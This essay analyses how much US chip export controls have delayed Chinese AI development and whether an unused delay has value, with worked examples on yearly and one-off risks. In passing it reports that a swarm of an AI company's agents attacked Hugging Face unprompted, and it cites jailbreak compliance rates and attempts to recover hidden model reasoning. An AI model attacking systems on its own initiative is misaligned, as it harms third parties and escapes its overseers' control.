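# What a year's delay to a rival's AI is worth if nobody uses it

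## What does a year of delay mean, and how much have chip controls bought?

Chip controls are export rules that limit a country's access to advanced AI chips, to the machines that make them, or to data centres that rent them out. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, partly to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons and partly to slow Chinese AI developers. Much of the debate over the controls is about how useful the extra time is. Many people on both sides think it matters only if somebody uses it for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do), for measures that protect society against misuse, or for negotiation. They are assuming that there is a delay and that somebody knows roughly how long it is, and neither is obvious.

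### What the chips are for

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its much more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. Only specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's and connected in their thousands, can do that much arithmetic in a few months.

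Running a finished model also takes chips, and training now involves more of the same work. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a problem, lets it make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to success, so training consists largely of running the model. American firms now use more than half their computing power (compute) for techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A country short of chips therefore trains weaker models and has less capacity to use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) emphasizes that even if Chinese models equalled American ones, the United States would have far more compute for using them across an economy.

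However, developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, better data and copying from stronger models. Epoch estimates that the Beijing firm Moonshot trained its November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. A chip shortage still slows a developer, but how much depends on what other resources the developer has.

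### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department issued the first rule in October 2022. It required a licence to sell China the more advanced chipmaking machines, or any chip above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of data transfer between chips. Applicants could expect a refusal. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded the limits, so the company sold China versions with slower data links, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed and set limits based on total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 Washington also banned the sale to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need, according to a survey of where Chinese firms get their computing power by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit.

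Since then the policy has changed repeatedly. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme for chip exports, and never replaced it. In December 2025 it reversed the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. The conditions were third-party testing in the United States, a cap on shipments to China at half of domestic sales, and a 25 per cent tariff. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Beijing, which prefers that they buy Chinese chips, then told them to hold off.

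Meanwhile, Chinese firms kept using American chips by other routes. They bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards meant for gaming and design, which fall just below the limits, and smuggled in some better chips. 80,000 Hours mentions one network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of relabelled chips. The largest channel was renting, because the rules restricted where chips could go but not who could use them there. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy at home. In 2025, four engineers who had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia flew there from Beijing with their training data on hard drives, packed 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

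Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required Chinese companies to get a licence to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian digest of agency reports, gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 H100s and adds that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also face tighter licensing. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, the engineers with the suitcases would probably have needed a licence under this rule.

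### Lead and delay

The lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it, whatever the cause. The delay is how much later the rival reaches it because of chip controls. If a rival is seven months behind but would have been three months behind with free access to chips, the lead is seven months and the delay is four. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month therefore counted. That figure is the lead, and it could have been just as accurate if the controls had caused no delay.

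Test scores are enough to estimate a lead, but estimating the delay also requires knowing when Chinese developers would have reached the same level without the controls, which nobody can observe. American developers started earlier, spend more and build on each other's work, so they would presumably have led anyway, by an unknown margin. The controls may also have pushed Chinese firms to develop more efficient methods and, led by Huawei, their own chips, which would shorten the delay. By definition, the delay cannot be longer than the lead unless Chinese developers would have overtaken American ones without the controls.

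A gap measured in months can mean two things. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is today) from a forward-looking one (how long until the laggard is where the leader is today). Published estimates nearly always give the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking one is a forecast. But the forward-looking gap often matters more for policy. A government that wants to know when a rival will match today's best American model has to guess, and it can go wrong by assuming that the next seven months will resemble the last seven.

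The amount of capability gained in a month also varies. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, scores them by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted a curve to METR's results and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 4.5 when *d* is 5.5 and 1.4 when *d* is 24. If a rival builds a model that handles eight-hour tasks exactly a year after the leader did, the leader's models will by then handle tasks of about thirty-six hours at the faster rate, or eleven at the slower one. A year's delay therefore matters more when progress is fast. It is also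 harder to achieve, because a given shortage of chips puts a rival behind by a given amount of capability, and the leader gains that amount in fewer months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch has the most careful estimate of the American lead. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the score of the best Chinese model at the time and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025 and ranged from four months to fourteen. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

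A RAND commentary in spring 2025 predicted that China would match American models within the year, but on the index no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April, by December. The estimate of a seven-month lead may well be too low, however. Epoch dates models by public release, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. A personal estimate in the newsletter adds two months to the lead for this reason. The choice of tests matters even more. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions nobody can train on, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. An American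 government study in May 2026 reached a similar figure.

Estimates from 2026 vary around Epoch's average. Many are for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these estimates overlap with estimates of China's lag. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, Mozilla puts them 4.4 months behind, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said four to seven, as NDTV reports. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed that the model compared with the best American ones. The American and British governments jointly judged it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested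 that the gap might be widening to nine months. The lead appears to have been between three and ten months for most of the past two years, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

### Thirteen months, less what copying recovers

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used compute to estimate how large the American lead should be. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half as long. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, which it estimates has closed about 6.5 months of the gap.

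The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) explains that in distillation, a developer prompts one model, collects its responses and trains another model on them, choosing prompts to target particular skills. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. American companies object to rivals doing it to theirs on a very large scale, against their terms of use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because the American firm has already paid for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled investors in January 2025, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

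The institute calibrated its 6.5-month figure partly on that experiment, and ChinaTalk concedes that such evidence is scarce. A large gain in a small model trained on the outputs of another model from the same company is weak evidence of how much a big Chinese model gains from a guarded American one. People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. In a report carried by NDTV, an American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary greatly from one skill to the next. Chan, a scholar of Chinese industry, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully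 explain what Chinese developers have achieved. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the institute's estimate.

Chinese developers might instead be closing the gap by making better use of the chips they have. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says a developer with less compute can do three things: improve algorithms and data faster than its rivals, reproduce their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead of the frontier, and each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with less compute more than those with more. Ho sees little reason to expect that of algorithmic discovery, since laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. ChinaTalk agrees, and includes the second and third in a broader category it calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves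 effort by riding close behind another. Followers also buy older training data cheaply, read about techniques that others have shown to work, and sometimes steal. On this view, the full benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months.

The starting ratio is also open to argument. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of roughly five. The institute derives 13 months from a ratio of 16, which is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. At that rate, even with no distillation, a fivefold advantage yields a lead of just under eight months, close to the lead Epoch observes. The comparison is not quite fair to the institute, since whole countries are not leading developers and a country's chips do many jobs besides building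 its best model. But it shows how much the 13 months, and hence the 6.5, depend on which compute figures are compared.

### Late models in November 2026

For most of this period, evidence of the controls' effects came from inferences like these. On 26 November 2026 Reuters published something closer to direct testimony, in a report carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, the Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. It still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. It had released Kimi K2 in July 2025,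 K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. On that schedule K4 would be due in January 2027, but it might not appear until the middle of the year.

Reuters named none of its sources, and a developer that is late has an obvious interest in blaming Washington. The rule had also been in force for only one week, so Moonshot's figure is a forecast of what would happen if it lost access completely. That may never happen; the company was already looking for capacity to rent in Europe and planned to turn to Chinese chipmakers. A doubled interval would also delay one model by about six months, not a year, and if Moonshot used the extra time to build a better model than it had planned, the delay in reaching a given capability would be shorter still.

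The reports also don't separate the effect of chip controls from that of safeguards against distillation. One of the sources said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because these safeguards had become more effective, and they come from American companies rather than export rules. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised collection. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest, and OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards. A grey market in China resells access to Anthropic's models, and when a model writes code, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden. The safeguards and chip controls also reinforce each other,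 because distillation lets a developer get by with fewer chips, so a chip shortage slows the developer more once the copying stops. No one can yet say how many weeks of Z.AI's delay are due to each.

### How much of the lead the controls account for

Converting any of this into a delay requires an estimate of how much compute Chinese developers would have had without US restrictions. The nearest thing to one comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Before Washington moved against overseas rental, the group tentatively estimated that compute cost Chinese firms about 60 per cent more than it would have without sanctions, while they spent about a quarter as much on chips as their American rivals. By this estimate, lower spending explains most of the gap in compute. With the same budgets and no controls, Chinese firms would have had about 1.6 times as much compute. At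 three and a quarter months per doubling, that is a delay of a little over two months.

It could easily be more. Budgets would have been larger without the controls, because firms spend little on chips they cannot buy, and orders for two million H200s suggest a good deal of unmet demand. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger effects. The last column shows the result if distillation recovers half of any lead, as the Institute for Progress found for the current one.

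| Chinese compute without the controls, as a multiple of the present amount | Delay with no distillation | Delay if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (the effect on price alone) | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| 13 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 16 times (parity with the top American developers) | 13 months | 6.5 months |

The controls could have caused a full year of delay only if they had cut Chinese compute to about a thirteenth of what it would otherwise have been, and if Chinese developers had gained almost nothing from copying. Neither is plausible. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they probably could not have matched American purchases even in an open market. Chinese tech giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance could have come closer.

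Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, says the controls work and that loopholes and distillation keep those developers close. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell them chips, has called the controls a failure. The evidence fits a more modest version of Anthropic's view. Despite large loopholes, the controls have delayed Chinese AI by between one and seven months. The delay could be at most nine or ten months, if the lead is as long as the private tests and unreleased models suggest and the controls account for all of it. The lower half of the one-to-seven-month range is easier to defend, because the upper half assumes Chinese firms were ready to spend several times what they did.

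Nobody has shown that chip controls delayed Chinese AI by a full year. The only measured gap longer than a year is the 14 months a Chinese model took to pass GPT-4, but that is a measure of the American lead, which had other causes. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule, and for most of the following year Chinese firms could still lawfully buy the A800 and H800. If the November 2026 rule and the defences against distillation both hold, the institute's calculation implies that the lead could grow towards 13 months. The share due to the controls would grow too, but estimating the delay would still require subtracting the effects of the American head start and American budgets.

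## Is delay worth anything if nobody uses it?

Suppose chip controls have put Chinese developers three months behind where they would otherwise be. One could argue that this achieves nothing on its own, because the controls can delay a dangerous Chinese capability but cannot prevent it, and the capability is just as dangerous when it arrives late. On this argument, only work done in the meantime can improve the outcome, so a delay is worthless if nobody uses it to do more safety, defensive or diplomatic work than they would have done anyway.

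The premise that controls only postpone a rival's AI is fairly safe. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a strong supporter of the controls, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. The premise that delay makes no difference to the danger is much weaker, because it is true of only some dangers. Much of the disagreement about unused delay arises because people have different dangers in mind.

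### Who makes the argument

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that when people proposed pausing AI development in 2023, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks there is one, and proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. But he insists that pacing will be "an empty exercise" unless the time goes into safety.

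Amodei's question is about American companies slowing themselves down. A company that does this gives up revenue and part of its lead, so it needs a benefit that justifies the loss. When Washington delays a rival instead, American AI developers give up very little, although chipmakers lose sales. So the argument that a delay must be used to be worthwhile doesn't automatically apply to delaying a rival.

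Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe. At Davos in January 2026, he complained that easing the controls left less time to understand the technology and its dangers, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). But he also values the lead for other reasons, especially military ones.

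A stricter version is common among people who expect superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) to be disastrous whoever builds it. They don't trust American developers to control such a system either, so they think delaying China helps only if Washington uses the lead to regulate its own companies or offers to lift the controls in exchange for a joint pause. Some support the controls in the hope that Washington will do one of these, while others oppose them because they think resentment in Beijing makes a pause less likely.

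In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the value of delay depends instead on whether superintelligence is near. If it were a few years away and reachable only with the best chips, holding China back for those years would let American firms get there first and gain a permanent advantage. If AI progress levelled off instead, the United States would have given up the world's largest chip market for a delay that gained it nothing. The reasoning follows Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, who think that much of chip policy depends on which of these futures is coming. Brookings judged in February 2026 that progress had levelled off, but that judgement now looks wrong. The developers of Firefox used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in April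 than in the whole of 2025, and by September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

### What the controls are supposed to achieve

Whether a delay is wasted depends on what it was for, and Washington has never settled on a purpose. Helen Toner is the interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose research helped inform the controls. She told 80,000 Hours that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the controls.

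Toner says officials first talked about Chinese weapons and human rights abuses. Observers soon pointed out that drones carry only small chips, and that the image and speech recognition used in surveillance doesn't need huge clusters either. The stated purpose then became to stop China from building very advanced AI. Toner finds this the most sensible of the three aims she describes, because building such systems does take large numbers of the best chips. Under David Sacks, the goal changed again, to keeping a large share of the world chip market for American companies. She thinks the aims were muddled partly because hostility to China was among the few things people in Washington agreed on, so a measure that hurt China could win support before anybody had worked out how to tell whether it was succeeding.

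If the aim is to keep the Chinese military weaker than the American one, each month of delay achieves that aim for a month. If the aim is safer AI, a month of delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. If the aim is market share, delay has no benefit, and the way to win is to sell China more chips. The Biden administration's policy, according to a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, was "to maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which leaves open what the lead was for. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Amodei used nearly the same words in September 2026. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.

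### The lead as the use

People who value the lead for its own sake can reply that the delay isn't wasted even if nobody uses the time for safety, because being ahead is itself the benefit.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) states this view most fully. It sketches two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China won't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing adopts them in its army and economy faster than democracies do. Anthropic expects the larger lead to deter aggression, make the United States a more attractive ally, give it leverage over Beijing, and give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI.

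Anthropic thinks months matter because a government can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American power grids, pipelines and networks while nobody else had anything similar. Avoiding that period benefits Americans even if nobody used the delay for alignment research.

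The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *America's chip export controls are working* (January 2026) that delaying China's AI helps deter an attack on Taiwan. He says China can easily out-manufacture the United States, so America could win a war over Taiwan only if better technology let it prevail in a short, limited conflict. As long as the United States is well ahead in AI, Chinese leaders can't rule out that American AI would somehow defeat their attack, which gives them one more reason to put it off. Smith thinks another five or ten years of peace might be enough for the danger to shrink by itself, because Xi Jinping might lose power to someone less warlike, China's ageing population might become less willing to fight, or India might grow strong enough to balance China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) also describes American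 policy as an attempt to delay an invasion of Taiwan.

Later in 2026, on his blog Noahpinion, Smith added an argument about cyberwar. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back. But if the country with the better AI can break into the other's computers and keep the other out of its own, the weaker side cannot retaliate in kind. Smith imagines China erasing the contents of American bank accounts, and asks whether the United States would launch nuclear missiles in return. This is a good reason to fear falling behind but a weaker reason to want a longer lead, because if the two countries were level, neither could attack with impunity.

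Smith concedes that it isn't clear how language models would be used in war, so the deterrent he describes consists largely of Chinese uncertainty. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks, "Lead in what?" A higher test score has no military effect unless it lets one side do something that the other cannot counter. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which no model supplies. Anthropic accepts some of this, saying that better models are not sufficient and that China could gain the advantage with slightly worse ones if it adopted them faster.

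Another difficulty is that the benefits Anthropic describes come from a lead of one to two years, while chip controls have probably added between one and seven months. A few months would rarely matter to a general who has spent years preparing an invasion, but they could matter a great deal to a hacker if a model like Mythos Preview is released in that time.

Bauschard also thinks a large American lead could cause the war it is meant to prevent. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI, so as to act before the advantage became permanent. Smith and Bauschard make different assumptions about what Chinese leaders expect. An American lead gives those leaders a reason to wait if they expect to catch up, but waiting makes their position worse if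 they expect to fall further behind every year. A modest, stable lead might therefore deter them better than the growing one in Anthropic's first scenario.

These objections are about whether the lead is large enough to deter war and whether it might provoke one. Neither depends on whether anybody uses the time for safety work. If Smith is right about Beijing's reasoning, war is less likely for as long as the delay lasts, even if nobody uses it.

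Setting norms is different, because someone has to write the rules and persuade other countries to follow them. A lead makes that easier, but if nobody does it, the delay produces no norms. Anthropic partly answers this by saying that AI carries the values of the political system in which it is developed, so American norms would spread as other countries adopted American models. But that depends on sales, and in Anthropic's own second scenario, Chinese companies win over poorer countries with cheaper, second-rate models.

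### If a short lead could become permanent

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei gave a reason why even a short delay might be decisive. He wrote that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). If the leader's models speed up its research, and faster research produces better models, a lead of a few months could keep growing after the controls had stopped mattering. The delay would have to come at the right time, but nobody would need to use it for safety work.

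Anthropic's 2028 paper is less definite. It warns that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line, but it also describes 2026 as a possibly unique opportunity to secure the lead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, questions the assumption that the competition will be decided within two years, and notes that Amodei had already published a version of the two scenarios in January 2025. If there is no decisive period, a short delay does not have the special importance this argument gives it.

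If an AI could become powerful enough to make factories, armies and alliances irrelevant, a short delay could matter enormously, but so would neglecting safety. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control such an AI. A country that used the delay only to get there first might not be able to control the system it built.

### Waiting for better information

Delay can also be useful because people learn things as time passes, so later decisions can be based on better information. Economists call this benefit option value.

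Suppose, with invented figures, that a government is deciding whether to sell a rival a large batch of chips. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sale will be harmless and bring in $15 billion, and a 10 per cent chance that it will lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. Selling now is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100, or $3.5 billion on average. Now suppose the government will learn within a year whether the sale is harmless, but the profit will have fallen to $12 billion by then. If it waits, it will sell only if the sale is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 12, or $10.8 billion on average. Waiting therefore gains $7.3 billion, even if nobody does any safety work that year. If the government learns nothing that year, the delayed sale is worth only $0.8 billion, which is $2.7 billion less than selling now.

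The example depends on the government being able to sell chips later but not to take them back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a company that owns enough chips can make "model after model", whereas one that rents them can be cut off at once. But withholding chips may be hard to undo as well. Brookings fears that Chinese chipmakers will fill the gap and that American suppliers will lose the high end of the Chinese market. Dmitri Alperovitch, whom Smith quotes, argues that Xi is determined to replace American chips anyway, so selling them now wouldn't save the market. If he is right, the loss from waiting is smaller.

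Useful information has already arrived. In February 2025 Amodei thought the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers stop building AI, and he expected to "learn a lot" over the next year or year and a half. Seventeen months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for now wanting to slow down. Most discoveries of this kind come from the most capable models, which are American, so their timing depends on American progress. If chip controls delay a Chinese developer by three months, it has three more months of other people's experience to draw on when it reaches each level of capability.

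Information that arrives during a delay can have option value even if nobody does any work in the meantime, but only if somebody is willing to change course because of it. A government that would sell the chips whatever it learned gains nothing from waiting.

### Risks that recur and risks that come once

The value of an unused delay depends heavily on the kind of harm. A yearly risk is a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, that may occur in each year that a rival or the public has a capability. A one-off risk is a harm, such as a developer losing control of a dangerous system, that is tied to the first time such a system is built, whenever that happens.

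For the yearly kind of risk, suppose, again with invented numbers, that once a rival has a certain capability, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious incident. Over the next ten years, the expected number of incidents is 10 × 0.02, or 0.20. If chip controls keep the capability from the rival for the first of those years, the number falls to 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, even if nobody uses the time. If people also use that year for work that halves the yearly risk, the number falls to 9 × 0.01, or 0.09.

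| Case | Years of exposure | Yearly risk | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| One unused year of delay | 9 | 2% | 0.18 |
| One year of delay, used to halve the risk | 9 | 1% | 0.09 |
| One unused year, with enough resentment to cancel the gain | 9 | 2.22% | 0.20 |
| One unused year, with more resentment | 9 | 3% | 0.27 |

The work prevents four and a half times as many incidents as the delay alone, so people who stress the use of time are right that most of the benefit comes from the work. But the unused year still prevents a tenth of the incidents. Some of the work's benefit may also not be due to the delay. If defenders could have halved the risk before the rival arrived even without the extra year, the expected number of incidents would have been 10 × 0.01, or 0.10, and the delay would have prevented only another 0.01. Delay adds most to the value of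 safety work when the work would otherwise finish too late.

For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as a world war, the chance that it happens at all is a better measure. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that chance is 18.3 per cent over ten years and 16.6 per cent over nine. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is 8.6 per cent over nine years. Again, removing one year lowers the chance much less than halving the yearly risk does.

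All this assumes that the dangerous period ends on a fixed date. If the rival's capability were instead dangerous for ten years after the rival acquired it, the expected number of incidents would be 0.20 with or without the delay, and the controls would only postpone the harm. The disagreement about yearly risks therefore depends on what ends the danger. Xi's departure, the ageing of China's population and the growth of India would all happen regardless of how advanced Chinese AI was. So would much routine work on computer security, which continues even in an unused year.

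If routine work steadily lowers the risk, an unused year is worth more than the table suggests. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 3.8 per cent and falls by 0.4 points a year, to 0.2 per cent in the tenth year. The total is still 0.20, but a one-year delay removes the most dangerous year and saves 0.038 instead of 0.02. The saving is just as large if the risk instead rises over time as the rival's models improve, because a rival that starts a year late doesn't reach its tenth and most dangerous year within the decade.

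One-off risk is different, because delay alone doesn't reduce it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when someone first builds a system too capable for its developers to control reliably. The chance is the same whether that happens in 2028 or 2029, unless someone has found a safer way to build it. Delaying China doesn't even postpone the danger, since American companies are ahead and will presumably build the system first, on their own schedule.

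Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that nothing fixes the risk at 10 per cent. But care, inspection and restraint all require people to act, so for this kind of risk his argument supports the view that unused delay is worthless.

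The one exception is a delay that makes a more careful developer more likely to build the system first, which could lower the one-off risk without any extra safety work. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent with an American developer and 15 per cent with a Chinese one, and chip controls raise the chance that an American developer builds it first from 90 to 95 per cent. The overall risk then falls from 10.5 to 10.25 per cent.

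Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. In American government tests using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The exception seems real but small, because those tests measured resistance to misuse rather than the ability to keep control of a system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

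### When an unused year does harm

Chip controls may also make a rival more hostile, or less willing to cooperate when something goes wrong. In the worked example, one unused year of delay leaves nine years of exposure, so the gain disappears if the yearly risk rises to 0.20 ÷ 9, or about 2.22 per cent. Above that, the controls do net harm, and at 3 per cent they raise the expected number of incidents from 0.20 to 0.27.

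More generally, if a delay of *d* years shortens a dangerous period of *T* years to *T* − *d*, it does net harm once the yearly risk rises by more than *d*/(*T* − *d*) of its starting level, whatever that level is. For one year out of ten, the threshold is a ninth, or about 11 per cent. If the delay is only a few months, a much smaller rise in risk from resentment is enough to cancel the benefit. For three months out of ten years, the threshold is 2.6 per cent, which would take the yearly risk from 2 to about 2.05 per cent. For seven months it is 6.2 per cent. Nobody can measure the danger from a rival state precisely enough to detect changes that small.

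People disagree about how much hostility the controls have added. Toner points out that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut off its access to technology, and she thinks the chip controls had some effect on relations but perhaps not a large one.

An unused delay does almost nothing to lower one-off risk, so any increase in that risk is a net loss. If resentment led both countries to hurry and raised the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 10.5 per cent, that increase could easily outweigh everything in the table, because such a catastrophe would be far worse than an attack on a power grid.

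### Which harms does the argument get right?

Delay that nobody uses is worth nothing, or almost nothing, against the danger that people lose control of the first AI system too capable for them to manage. It is also worth nothing for establishing rules and treaties, which do not come about just because one country is ahead.

Even if nobody uses the delay, it can prevent some hacking by a hostile state. An intelligence agency that gets a powerful hacking tool three months late has three fewer months to use it, and the break-ins it would have made in that time don't necessarily happen later, because companies keep fixing their software. Delay could also reduce the risk of war if a lead makes Beijing cautious, but it is uncertain whether a lead would lower that risk or raise it.

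The value of delay is less obvious for misuse by the public. Delaying a Chinese developer's release of an open-weight model keeps it from criminals and terrorists for longer, but this helps only if no American company gives away an equally capable model in the meantime. Once the model is released, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so the danger has no clear end.

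The argument is mostly right about present-day repression, but for a different reason. People suffer under surveillance every year, so a year with less surveillance would be valuable even if nobody used the year. But if Toner is right that face and speech recognition need little computing power, chip controls do little to postpone this surveillance. They could do more to delay AI that replaces the human enforcers authoritarian governments still depend on, which Anthropic fears will come next.

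For the harms that the argument gets wrong, a realistic delay has little benefit unless the harm is very great. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, a three-month delay that nobody uses prevents an expected 0.005 incidents, or one for every 200 such delays. A reduction that small could justify an export regime that costs American companies billions of dollars in sales if the incident is a war over Taiwan, but hardly if it is a regional power cut.

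## Does a rival's delay lead the front-runners to slow down for safety?

Because American companies are ahead, delaying China does not postpone the first system too capable to control reliably. Chip controls give alignment researchers more time only if an American company slows its own capability work and lets the gap shrink.

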